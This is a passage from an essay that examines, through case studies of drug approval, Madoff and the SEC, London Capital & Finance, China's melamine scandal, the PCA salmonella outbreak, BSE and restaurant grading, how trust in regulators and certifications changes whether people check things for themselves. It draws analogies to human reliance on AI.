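In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin published a randomised trial with 2,944 US adults. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% of participants wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

Participants also chose between two free cholesterol drugs with the same side effects. One lowered cholesterol and reduced heart attacks, and the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Another choice was between two heartburn drugs with the same benefits and harms, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. Some participants read no explanation, some read a short one, and some read the explanation with advice to ask for the better-proven drug.

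| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

In *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, Henry (2011) reports that the explanations were only 23 and 37 words long. For the cholesterol drug, participants read that nobody knew whether it would help patients feel better or live longer. For the new heartburn drug, they read that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used it. The added advice made no difference.

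Without an explanation, about two-thirds of participants chose the new heartburn drug, although nothing they had read suggested it was better. They may have thought the FDA would approve a new drug only if it improved on the old one, or they may have liked new things. The trial can't distinguish between these reasons because it varied what people knew about the drugs, not what they believed about the FDA. But a sentence or two of explanation probably wouldn't have changed so many choices if participants had already known how much remains uncertain after a drug is approved.

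In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, a London School of Economics (LSE) study, Cherla asked 1,105 US adults in May 2025 to imagine being a woman with lung cancer whose doctor mentions a recently approved drug. At first, 67.4% said they would be likely to take it. That share fell to 57.3% after each participant read one of five statements about a gap in the evidence. It fell most, by 14.6 percentage points, among those who learned that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours.

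Everyone in Cherla's study answered the same question twice, as in the Swiss survey of AI labels, and could guess what the researcher expected. *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs and Patients' Treatment Preferences*, an LSE trial planned for 3,000 current and former cancer patients, adds a control group that receives no such information. Only 37.1% of Cherla's participants were certain at the start that the drug would work well, and this barely changed afterwards. The woman in the scenario had tried two other treatments, and only one in ten patients like her survive five years, so taking a doubtful drug can be a sensible gamble in her position.

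An official disclaimer may do little to correct a misreading of approval. Craven (2026), in *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs*, reports on a survey of 1,597 US cancer patients who read that a drug was "conditionally approved", did not have full approval and could lose its approval at short notice. Of these patients, 51.6% still believed that the drug had been extensively tested for safety, and only 12.6% believed that it had not. The disclaimer described the drug's legal status but not what testing it had undergone, and patients seem to have assumed the testing they usually associate with approval.

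### Drugs called "breakthrough"

The FDA can speed up a drug's development by designating it a "breakthrough therapy" on the basis of preliminary evidence. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested how the public understands the word "breakthrough". Participants read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug. About 25% of those who saw the word "breakthrough" or "promising" thought the drug was "very effective", compared with 11% of those who read only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA: 'Breakthrough' talk in FDA press releases could unfairly sway consumers*.

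The word "breakthrough" also led 31% of participants to believe wrongly that the drug was proven to save lives. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 10% to 16% believed this when the description included further explanation. At the end, participants compared two descriptions of a drug for a life-threatening condition, and more than 90% chose the one containing the word "breakthrough".

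"Promising" isn't an official designation, yet it impressed people about as much as an official designation did. Part of the effect must come from the everyday meaning of the words, so a drug company's press office could probably produce the same effect without the FDA. An official designation matters more because doctors and journalists keep repeating it.

### Do doctors know better?

Many doctors misunderstand FDA approval, so patients may not be able to rely on them to explain it. In 2016 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a survey of US internists and specialists. They contacted 1,148 physicians, and 692 replied, according to Deak (2016), in *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards*. Cardiovascular Business' *Survey finds most physicians do not understand FDA approval process* reports that 73% wrongly believed that an approved drug must be about as effective as drugs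 already on the market, and 70% wrongly believed that the FDA requires an effect large enough to matter clinically. It also reports that 52% wrongly thought the FDA requires strong evidence, such as a randomised trial, for "breakthrough" drugs.

Medical training evidently doesn't keep doctors from misreading approval, though more specific knowledge may help. Specialists did better than internists. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 58% of pharmacists answered at least two questions about approval standards correctly, compared with 27% of physicians in the earlier survey. The surveys were separate, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. A later update, *Physician perceptions of FDA Breakthrough Therapy designation*, found that physicians were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term.

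Doctors' mistakes matter because patients rely on their doctors. Forrest and colleagues interviewed 30 breast cancer patients, who differed widely on what approval meant. Some thought it meant that a drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment, while others doubted that every approved drug was right for them. When they were unsure about a treatment, they relied on their physicians' expertise.

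*How Much of a Cancer Drug Is Too Much?* (Allen, 2026) describes the case of Chuck Manski, an economist who studies decisions under uncertainty. Manski had severe side effects after six months on nivolumab, a melanoma treatment. The FDA's protocol called for a year, and his oncologist couldn't explain why, except that the drug was FDA-approved, "so that's what we use". Manski read the medical journals, found no evidence that a year was the best length, and stopped treatment. Doctors in Canada, Israel and Sweden were already giving lower doses or shorter courses of such drugs. One patient's experience can't show that six months is enough, and few patients could have done the reading he did. But his doctor had taken the approval of a treatment plan as proof that no shorter plan would work, and had stopped questioning its length.

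### Vioxx

Vioxx is the best-known case of harm discovered after approval. The FDA approved this arthritis painkiller in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it after finding that it caused heart attacks and strokes.

Confidence in the FDA can't explain why patients chose Vioxx over older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen, because the FDA had approved those too. Marketing and doctors' advice are better explanations, and Merck promoted Vioxx heavily to both patients and doctors.

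Confidence in the regulator could have made the advertising more persuasive. Schwartz and Woloshin report that about 40% of Americans wrongly believe that the FDA permits advertising only for extremely effective drugs or drugs without serious side effects. To them, every television drug advert carries the FDA's endorsement. Because marketing and trust strengthen each other, we can't isolate the effect of one by subtracting the effect of the other. No study in this literature has measured how many fewer prescriptions doctors would have written if they or their patients had trusted the FDA less.

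It is also unclear how much checking would have helped. A patient couldn't have detected the risk by taking the drug, because a heart attack in an older person with arthritis looks the same whatever caused it. A doctor could have found a trial published in 2000 in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. But Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and a busy doctor would have struggled to settle the dispute. If doctors checked less because they trusted the FDA, they gave up a check that could have helped but might well have missed the risk.

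Patients can also keep trusting a drug after the regulator decides against it. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer because trials had not confirmed a benefit. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* describes resistance from survivors convinced the drug had saved their lives. Patients who had done badly on it were less able to testify. For the survivors, experience and hope outweighed the FDA's decision, much as experience outweighed certification in the AI experiments.

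### When trusting approval serves patients

Trusting the FDA can still be reasonable. Patients see the drugs it approves and rarely hear of those it keeps out. In the early 1960s the agency held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American woman who relied on the FDA's decisions would have been safer than one who relied on her own reading of the manufacturer's claims.

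Misunderstanding what approval means is also harmless unless it leads to a worse decision. A patient who thinks her blood pressure drug is "extremely effective", when it is only moderately effective, should probably take it anyway. She is more likely to go wrong on questions that approval doesn't settle, such as which of two approved drugs is better or whether six months of treatment would work as well as a year.

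Distrust also has drawbacks. In *Physicians' Trust in the FDA's Use of Product-Specific Pathways*, a majority of physicians preferred additional safety tests for generic drugs even when there was no physiological reason for them. Such tests would delay cheaper medicines. Many of the same physicians were still comfortable prescribing the drugs without the tests, and patients presumably benefited from that confidence. Likewise, the participants in Cherla's study who turned against the cancer drug weren't necessarily better off, because it might have helped some of them.

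### From medicines to AI

Several people have proposed that governments approve AI as they approve drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted new AI models released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

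The United States has no such system for AI in general, although the FDA does authorise AI medical devices. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, an early December proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, noted that no federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release. Americans who assume a chatbot has been through something like drug approval are therefore making a bigger mistake than the 39% in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial, who only exaggerated what a real approval meant.

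If the government did start approving models, people would probably read too much into that as well. The June order concerns cybersecurity. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that testing is most feasible in this area, because a model either exploits a software vulnerability or doesn't. But a model could pass that test and still give bad medical advice. A quarter of Americans think approved drugs have no serious side effects, so they could easily take "government-reviewed" to mean that a chatbot's answers are correct.

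The comparison is weaker in other respects. A drug has a known formula and stays the same after approval, but, as Just Security points out, an AI system's behavior depends on further training, how people use it and what it connects to. Schwartz and Woloshin recommend drugs with a long track record, and European regulators mark newer medicines with a black triangle to show that monitoring continues. An AI system that its developer updates every few weeks might always need such a mark.

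Drug approval also rests on trials in patients, even if they are short, and most AI systems go through no comparable testing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, complains that there is no clear public standard for what would make a model "safe". Without one, even a well-informed user couldn't say what an approval had established.

Most patients have few ways to check a drug for themselves, since they can't test a pill before swallowing it and may never learn whether it helped them. AI users can often check a particular answer by opening a source or redoing a sum, so if an approval makes them less careful, they may skip checks that would have worked.

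## Investors who took comfort from financial regulators

Investors can check many things before handing over money, such as who holds the assets and whether the promised returns make sense. Two official inquiries recorded how a regulator's involvement affected such checks. One concerned Bernard Madoff's fund business in New York, and the other London Capital & Finance, a British company that sold bonds to the public.

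### Madoff and the SEC

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to earn steady profits by trading shares and options. He confessed in December 2008. Prosecutors said he had cost investors at least $13 billion and possibly as much as $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. Its inspector general, David Kotz, interviewed 122 people to find out why it had not stopped him. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators that the SEC had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's fund business. Staff never confirmed with an independent third party that he had made the trades he reported, which Kotz's outside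 experts considered the most important step in any suspected Ponzi scheme. They came close several times:

- In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, a central body that could show which shares Madoff held. They got the records from Madoff instead.
- In the first of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, they drafted a letter asking an industry body for his trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
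- In the second, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The official who received the reply did not follow it up.
- In the last investigation, which followed a complaint listing about 30 warning signs, the industry body reported that Madoff had held no options on a date the staff had asked about. They took no further steps.

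Madoff even used one SEC examination to fend off another. In May 2005, two examiners from the SEC's New York office caught him contradicting himself, according to *How they failed to catch Madoff* (Stewart, 2011). Madoff replied that he had already given the information to the SEC in Washington. The examiners had not known that Washington was examining him too. Washington told them its work was finished "for all intents and purposes", although it had reached no conclusions. Their supervisor then told them not to contact the funds that channelled money to Madoff. One examiner recalled the supervisor warning that those funds might withdraw their money and that the SEC could be sued if its suspicions were wrong. The supervisor denied that lawsuits were a factor. The examiners' final report listed three minor technical violations.

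Kotz found that the SEC reassured people who were unsure about investing when it examined Madoff, or firms that did business with him, and found no fraud. Madoff told potential investors about the examinations and cited them when people hesitated. An examination that misses a fraud can do more harm than no examination if it encourages more people and firms to invest, as Kotz concluded the SEC's work had.

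### Doubts that a clean record outweighed

The best-documented of these investors is Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm. One of its funds had an indirect stake in Madoff's business. In November 2003 the fund's manager, Nat Simons, wrote to colleagues that the firm did not know how Madoff made money for it. The firm's risk manager could not find the trading volume that Madoff's strategy would have required.

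In *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*, Varma quotes Simons's warning that losing Renaissance's whole investment with Madoff would wipe out 80% of that year's profits. Some colleagues wanted to sell, while others took comfort from Madoff having survived an SEC investigation. They halved the stake. Stewart reports that Simons later said they would have sold all of it if they had not understood that the SEC had cleared Madoff. They eventually sold the rest.

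Renaissance's own checks found the problem, but the firm acted less decisively because it had confidence in the SEC. Trust in a regulator can therefore substitute for an investor's own judgment after a check as well as before one, much as people sometimes follow AI advice they already suspect is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on the quality of the SEC's work. Simons's e-mail put the average return at 12.16% a year. Suppose that a safe alternative paid 5%, and that a fraud would lose everything within the year. If f is the chance of fraud, staying invested is better on average when

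12.16(1 − f) − 100f > 5

This holds only if f is below about 6.4%. Now suppose that the investor's own checks suggest a 20% chance of fraud, and that the SEC then examines the firm and finds nothing. If s is the chance that the examination would have caught a fraud, and it never accuses an honest firm, the chance of fraud becomes

0.2(1 − s) ÷ [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8]

| Chance that the examination catches a fraud | Chance of fraud after a clean result | Better choice |
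|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | Stay |
| 50% | 11.1% | Leave |
| 10% | 18.4% | Leave |

The investor should stay only if the examination would catch at least 73% of frauds. The SEC's chance of catching this one was far lower, because its staff never tested whether the trades existed. Before Simons's e-mail, the only inquiries into the fund business that Kotz describes were from 1992, and they concentrated on an associate of Madoff's. Outsiders could learn that the SEC had found nothing without learning how thorough its inquiries were.

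Kotz found that numerous other private firms did basic checks, without any legal power to demand information, and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. Many did not believe that such a common strategy could produce his returns. Several doubted his options trading because they could find no sign that anyone had taken the other side. They relied on the same warning signs that the SEC had considered and dismissed.

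Checking could therefore have prevented losses, at least for professionals. Ordinary savers would have gained less from checking, because few could have analysed an options strategy. They could have asked an adviser, but the SEC's record might have reassured the adviser too.

The SEC nearly missed Renaissance's doubts. An examiner came across the e-mails in 2004 while reviewing Renaissance. When he called the firm, its compliance officer said that Renaissance had reduced its stake, but not because of the concerns in the e-mails. Renaissance was taking comfort from a regulator that it had not told about its suspicions. If other doubters also assumed that the SEC knew more than they did, their confidence may have kept the SEC from getting some of the tips it needed.

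### London Capital & Finance

The SEC at least examined the business Madoff's clients invested in, but investors in London Capital & Finance (LCF) could take comfort from an authorisation that had little to do with the product they were buying.

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which are essentially IOUs. An investor lends money to a company, which pays fixed interest and repays the loan after an agreed period if it can. LCF lent the money on to other businesses. By December 2018 it had raised about £237 million from 11,625 people, an average of roughly £20,400 each. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, then stepped in over misleading advertising, and LCF collapsed the following month. Its administrators first estimated that investors might get back as little as 20% of their money.

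Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, examined how the FCA had handled the firm. The answer turned partly on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between the activities a regulator oversees and those it does not. Parliament sets the FCA's perimeter, and LCF operated on both sides of it:

| | Inside the perimeter? |
|---|---|
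| LCF as a firm, which the FCA first authorised for credit business | Yes |
| LCF's advertisements for its bonds | Yes |
| Issuing the bonds | No |

LCF used its authorised status to promote the bonds. Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, called the result a "halo effect", meaning the respectability that regulation gives a firm. Here it extended to bonds whose issue the FCA did not regulate. An investor who looked for LCF among the FCA's authorised firms would have found a genuine entry, and might have thought no further checks were needed.

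Many investors misunderstood what they were buying. Bondholders often told Gloster's team that they had not thought of their investments as mini-bonds. Some people phoned the FCA to check. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021), call-handlers sometimes reassured callers about the bonds because the FCA had authorised the firm. They also wrongly told some callers that the national compensation scheme covered the bonds.

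These callers made their own check instead of letting trust in a regulator replace it. They asked about the product's overseer rather than trying to inspect the product, which is the sensible check Onora O'Neill recommends. It failed because the FCA's own staff had been misled by the halo effect.

Other callers alleged fraud, and a number of times call-handlers did not pass the allegations on. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive from 2016, said that the warnings were among 200,000 calls and that the FCA had inherited no system for finding them. FCA staff repeatedly told Gloster's team that fraud was a matter for the police. An investor who expected the FCA to act on warnings about a firm it had authorised would have been wrong about that too.

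### Why the halo effect is hard to avoid

The FCA's chair told the Treasury Committee that LCF's investors had received warnings that the FCA did not regulate the bonds and that the compensation scheme did not cover them. The committee still thought the halo effect was unavoidable as long as an FCA-authorised firm can also do business that the FCA does not regulate.

The evidence it heard suggests several reasons. One FCA director called the perimeter "inherently complicated", because firms can fall within it in different ways and it keeps changing. For example, funeral plans were about to come under the FCA, and "buy now, pay later" credit was likely to follow. Another director said his job would have been easier if the FCA, the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme had all had the same perimeter. To read an authorisation correctly, a saver has to know what the firm may do, whether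 the authorisation covers this product and who will pay if the firm fails. The firm has little reason to explain this clearly if the confusion helps it sell.

The halo effect of authorisation also persists when a regulator is overstretched, because an investor who sees only the word "authorised" would not know about the strain. The number of firms under the FCA rose from 26,000 in 2014 to 59,000 in 2019, after it took over consumer credit. Bailey said the new firms "swamped" its capacity to supervise, particularly the small ones.

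Gloster, however, did not accept limited resources as an excuse. She told the committee that the FCA had missed the warning signs because it failed to look at LCF as a whole, lacked enthusiasm for looking beyond its regulatory perimeter, and had inadequate technology and policies. SEC staff could take sworn testimony from Madoff and caught him in contradictions, but accepted his explanations. People who judge a regulator by its budget and legal powers can be badly wrong about how well it will use them.

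An AI company could benefit from the same confusion without saying anything false, for instance if it had FDA clearance for software that reads X-rays and also sold a health chatbot that no agency had examined.

The British government eventually compensated LCF's investors for 80% of their initial investment, up to £68,000. The minister responsible, John Glen, gave the halo effect as one of three reasons. He also said he had seen no evidence that the FCA's failures were the primary cause of the losses. The investors could not have counted on compensation, since the government had set up only two other such schemes in three decades. Many bank depositors, by contrast, know in advance that the state will repay them.

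### When the state promises repayment

Deposit insurance repays savers if their bank fails. In the decision rule for checking, trust in a supervisor lowers p, the chance that something is wrong, while insurance lowers L, the loss if it is. Either change makes checking less worthwhile. Economists can study the effect of insurance more rigorously than that of trust, because insurance starts on a known date and often covers some people but not others.

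Russia introduced deposit insurance for households but not for firms in 2004. Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2013), in *Deposit Insurance, Banking Crises, and Market Discipline*, used this difference to test whether insured depositors paid less attention to the safety of their banks. They measured how strongly deposits responded to a bank's capitalisation (the cushion of its owners' money that absorbs losses), since careful depositors should prefer better-capitalised banks.

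They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people affected by a policy with the change among people who were not. In this invented example, the figures show how many percentage points faster deposits grew at well-capitalised banks than at weak ones:

| | Before insurance | After insurance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households (insured) | 10 | 3 | −7 |
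| Firms (uninsured) | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The firms' fall of 1 point serves as an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed in the period. Subtracting it from the households' fall leaves 6 points as the estimated effect of insurance. This method assumes that households and firms would have changed by the same amount without insurance.

Household deposits became markedly less sensitive to banks' capitalisation than firms' deposits did. Russia had a banking crisis at about the same time, but Karas and colleagues show that differing responses to the crisis do not explain the result. This is strong evidence that people check less when the state protects them, and it comes from what they did with their savings rather than from survey answers.

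Deposit insurance provides weaker evidence about trust in a regulator's competence. A fully insured household can sensibly ignore its bank's finances even if it thinks the supervisors are hopeless, because it expects its money back either way. Someone who stops checking an AI system because a regulator seems competent usually has no such guarantee, so the user, or a patient or client, bears the loss if the output is wrong.

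### When the promise fails

A few American states tried deposit insurance before 1920, and some of the schemes could not pay out as promised. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) examines these schemes, which started at different times and covered only some of each state's banks and other deposit-taking institutions. Calomiris and Jaremski could therefore compare insured banks with uninsured ones, and the different start dates helped them separate the effect of insurance from other changes.

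Before deposit insurance, the fear of losing depositors had restrained the banks. Insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. They expanded because farm prices rose during the First World War. When prices fell, the insured systems collapsed and suffered especially high losses.

*Stealing Deposits*, a Cato Institute research brief on the study, reports that deposits flowed most strongly into insured banks in the counties where the price rises had the biggest effect. Depositors "seemingly believed" that the insurance schemes could protect them, but the collapse left them with losses. This belief is inferred from where they put their money. If the inference is right, their mistake resembles over-reliance on AI under a weak regulator, because they relied on a public body that lacked the means to do what they expected.

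The banks' response also supports the game-theoretic models' prediction that developers may become less safe once users stop checking. Russian banks that had relied more on household deposits before deposit insurance stood to lose more of their depositors' scrutiny. Karas, Pyle and Schoors, in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk*, found that larger losses of scrutiny led to larger increases in risk. A fall in checking may therefore do more damage than a calculation with a fixed error rate suggests, because the people being checked can change their behavior. AI developers face other pressures, including lawsuits and large corporate buyers, so their response could be smaller.

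### What failures alone can't show

People investigated Madoff and LCF because investors lost money. No comparable inquiry records what happened when an investor trusted a regulator and all went well. The cases therefore can't show how often such trust is misplaced. Some invented figures illustrate the problem:

| | Honest | Fraudulent | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 authorised firms | 990 | 10 | 1% |
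| 1,000 unauthorised firms | 900 | 100 | 10% |

In this example, an investor who chose authorised firms at random would avoid fraud 99% of the time, and would face a tenth of the risk of someone who chose unauthorised ones. But someone who read only about the ten authorised frauds would see only cases where investors' trust in the regulator was misplaced. The real proportions could be better or worse. The three British compensation schemes don't show what they are, because many other investment firms failed over the same decades without such a scheme.

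The private firms that avoided Madoff present a similar problem. They look wise because he was a fraud. Other investors must also have turned down honest managers whose results seemed too good and missed out on profitable investments, but that kind of under-reliance doesn't lead to Senate hearings.

It is also hard to know what investors would have done without the regulator's reassurance. The clearest evidence is from Renaissance, which Simons said would have left entirely. He said this later, and anyone with money in a famous fraud has a reason to blame the SEC. But according to Varma, the SEC's record was already part of the argument over what to do, so Simons's explanation is credible for that firm.

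Other investors may have had stronger reasons to invest than trust in a regulator. Madoff's returns were very steady, and he made his fund attractive by accepting only select investors. He had turned Renaissance away when it tried to invest directly. Some of his clients would probably have invested even if the SEC had never heard of him. Mini-bonds can also sell without the appearance of regulatory approval. They usually come from companies with loyal customers, and Glen named the brewer BrewDog and the chocolate maker Hotel Chocolat as examples. LCF had no such following, so its authorised status may have mattered more, but high interest rates would have tempted some people anyway.

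Gloster did not determine whether the FCA's failures caused investors' losses, but she thought it at least possible that earlier action would have reduced them. Even if earlier action would have reduced the losses, that would not show how many people bought the bonds because they trusted the FCA. To find out, researchers would have to follow investors in both authorised and unauthorised firms, including the many that never made the news.

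## Food safety marks and inspections that consumers trusted

Investors who doubted Madoff could look for evidence that he had made his trades, but parents can't test infant formula for poison. They depend on the manufacturer and the authorities to keep contaminated tins off the shelves. If the authorities fail, children suffer, but their parents wouldn't necessarily have prevented the harm by trusting the authorities less.

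### Infant formula in China

From 2000, China's quality inspection agency, AQSIQ, excused some companies from routine inspection. According to *Inspection exemptions for food producers cancelled* (2008), by the state news agency Xinhua, a company could apply if it had a long record of quality, a large market share and high enough standards. Its products also had to pass three official inspections in a row. After that, the company reported on its own quality, and AQSIQ spot-checked it once a year. Food producers printed the exemption on their packaging, where it looked like an award even though it meant less frequent inspections.

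The dairy company Sanlu held this status, yet in 2008 inspectors found more melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, in its products than in any other company's (Zhao and Lim, *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal*, 2008). Suppliers had added melamine to watered-down milk to make it seem richer in protein. The usual protein test, the Kjeldahl method, measures all the nitrogen in a sample, so it can't distinguish protein from other sources of nitrogen (*Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*). Melamine is about 67% nitrogen by weight and milk protein about 16%, so a gram of melamine registers as roughly four grams of protein.

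*Chronicle of a Health Crisis* (Tillett, 2009) reports that Sanlu's formula contained up to 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram. Authorities don't usually act on infant food that contains less than 1 milligram per kilogram. *Has China Learned from Melamine Scandal?* (Food Safety News) reports that at least 300,000 babies drank contaminated formula and at least six died. Many of the babies developed kidney stones, and some had kidney failure.

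Sanlu had reportedly received complaints since December 2007. Beijing Review's *China Fights Uphill Battle for Food Safety* (2008) describes a customer who deleted his online posts after the company gave him milk products worth over 2,000 yuan (about $286). City officials learned of the contamination in early August 2008 but did not warn the public, who heard about it only in September. On 17 September, AQSIQ cancelled all inspection exemptions for food producers and ordered companies to stop publicising them.

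Routine inspections would probably have missed the melamine anyway, because nobody tested dairy products for it. The state also did not supervise the milk collection centres, where much of the tampering took place. Inspectors eventually found melamine in formula from 21 other companies. Ending the exemptions brought inspectors back, but they also needed to test for melamine, and AQSIQ said it would add that test.

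Researchers can only infer whether parents relied on Sanlu's exemption. Companies presumably advertised their exemptions because they thought shoppers cared about them. But parents may also have chosen Sanlu's formula because it was cheap, or because the company advertised a testing process with 1,100 steps on television. To separate these influences, researchers would have needed to ask parents about the exemption before the scandal, or to compare a brand's sales before and after it received an exemption.

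Even parents who distrusted the exemption couldn't test formula for melamine, so confidence in AQSIQ can't have made them skip a check of their own. But it could have influenced which brand they bought. After the scandal, Chinese purchases of foreign formula rose from 120,600 tons in 2008 to almost 600,000 tons in 2009. Some parents travelled to Hong Kong and Macau and emptied the shops there. They still couldn't test what they bought, so they were relying on different manufacturers and regulators. Some Chinese producers, such as Sanyuan in Beijing, did not have contaminated formula, but parents couldn't tell that from the tins.

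### The buyers who could have checked

Companies that buy ingredients can do much more than consumers to protect themselves, such as testing samples, visiting factories and refusing to deal with a supplier. Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanut products to other food companies. In March 2008, AIB, a private auditing firm, rated the food safety of its plant in Blakely, Georgia, as "superior". Over the following year, investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to PCA's products. The outbreak made at least 714 people ill and killed nine, according to HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak*.

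*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) describes serious weaknesses in the audit. PCA knew in advance when the auditor was coming. The auditor specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella. PCA's own tests had found salmonella as early as June 2007. The audit was a basic one that cost about $1,000, whereas AIB's most thorough audits cost $20,000 to $30,000, according to Food Engineering's *FDA recalls continue on salmonella*. PCA itself had hired AIB, so the auditor had a reason to keep the company happy.

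Unlike the people who ate the peanut butter or the parents in China, PCA's corporate customers could inspect its plants themselves. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé sent its own auditors to the Blakely plant in 2002 and to PCA's Texas plant in 2006. At Blakely they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. They noted similar problems in Texas, and Nestlé refused to buy from PCA.

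Kellogg did buy from PCA. Its chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress that the company had relied on outside audits, suppliers' certificates, and its own tests of ingredients and assessments of risky ones. Henry Waxman, a congressman at the hearing, pointed out that an earlier outside audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no "critical control points", the stages at which a factory controls hazards such as salmonella. A buyer who read that audit closely would have had good reason to visit the plant.

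This is better evidence of substitution than the Chinese case, because Nestlé's experience shows that a buyer's own inspection could work. Powell and colleagues conclude that buyers tend to treat an audit as full verification when it is only a snapshot. However, Kellogg kept some of its own checks, and it might have skipped a factory visit to save money even without AIB's rating. Nestlé's audits also came before the 2008 rating, so they don't show how a careful buyer would have responded to it.

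AIB was not a regulator either, and it used its own private standard, so the case most directly shows what can happen when companies trust a private rating. But trusting government inspections would have been no safer, since state inspectors had found only minor problems at Blakely. At the hearing, Congressman John Dingell complained that some food companies relied too much on the FDA and on accepted industry practices.

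Mackay thought companies should be able to rely on the FDA, and said an inspection that everybody could trust would be better than having each company repeat the work. The recall involved products from more than 350 companies. If each had commissioned a $20,000 audit, they would have spent more than $7 million to examine the same supplier, when one good inspection could have served them all. Small companies might not have been able to afford an audit. The buyers' mistake was to rely on inspections without finding out how good they were.

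A hospital that buys an AI tool is in much the same position as Kellogg. It can test the tool on its own records before using it on patients, who usually can't test it themselves. If the hospital skips that test because a regulator has approved the tool, it is trusting the regulator instead of doing a check that could have worked.

Shoppers can protect themselves from some food hazards. Thorough cooking kills salmonella in chicken, for example, so someone who undercooked it because they trusted food inspectors would give up a useful precaution. This would resemble the lulling effect that Viscusi described. Neither scandal can show whether people behave this way, because cooking would not have removed the melamine and people generally eat peanut butter without cooking it.

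### Assurances about British beef

The British government's assurances about beef may have affected people whose job was to keep it safe. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British cattle suffered an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease. The government thought the risk to humans was remote, but introduced precautions in case it was wrong.

Officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some of these statements failed to explain that beef's safety depended on the industry following the precautions properly. The public got the impression that humans could not catch BSE. Driver (2000) reports in *BSE* that the industry's advertising also exaggerated the safety of beef. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time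 the Inquiry reported, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

Shoppers couldn't inspect beef for BSE, but they could have eaten something else. If the assurances persuaded them to keep buying beef, confidence in the government increased their exposure, though it didn't replace any check they could have made themselves. The people who carried out and enforced the precautions could do more to protect people, but the BSE Inquiry found that the government had not told them about the possible risk to humans either. It also found that the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten humans had made the precautions less rigorous.

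The same could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator considers a diagnostic tool safe as long as a doctor reviews every result. If the regulator announces only that the tool is safe, doctors may review the results less carefully, making the tool less safe than the regulator thought.

The Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed what it said. The public still felt betrayed and became less confident in what the government said about risk. Similarly, in *Certified But Imperfect*, people were more disappointed by an unreliable AI system if it had been certified. Lost trust can also do harm, since people may ignore a later assurance that is true.

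### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Official information can also make consumers more discriminating. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but diners did not see the results at the door. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. In response, the county required restaurants to display a grade in the window from January 1998, though each city could decide whether to adopt the rule. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

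*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants' revenue before and after they received hygiene grades. Before grading, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. After grading, where restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them.

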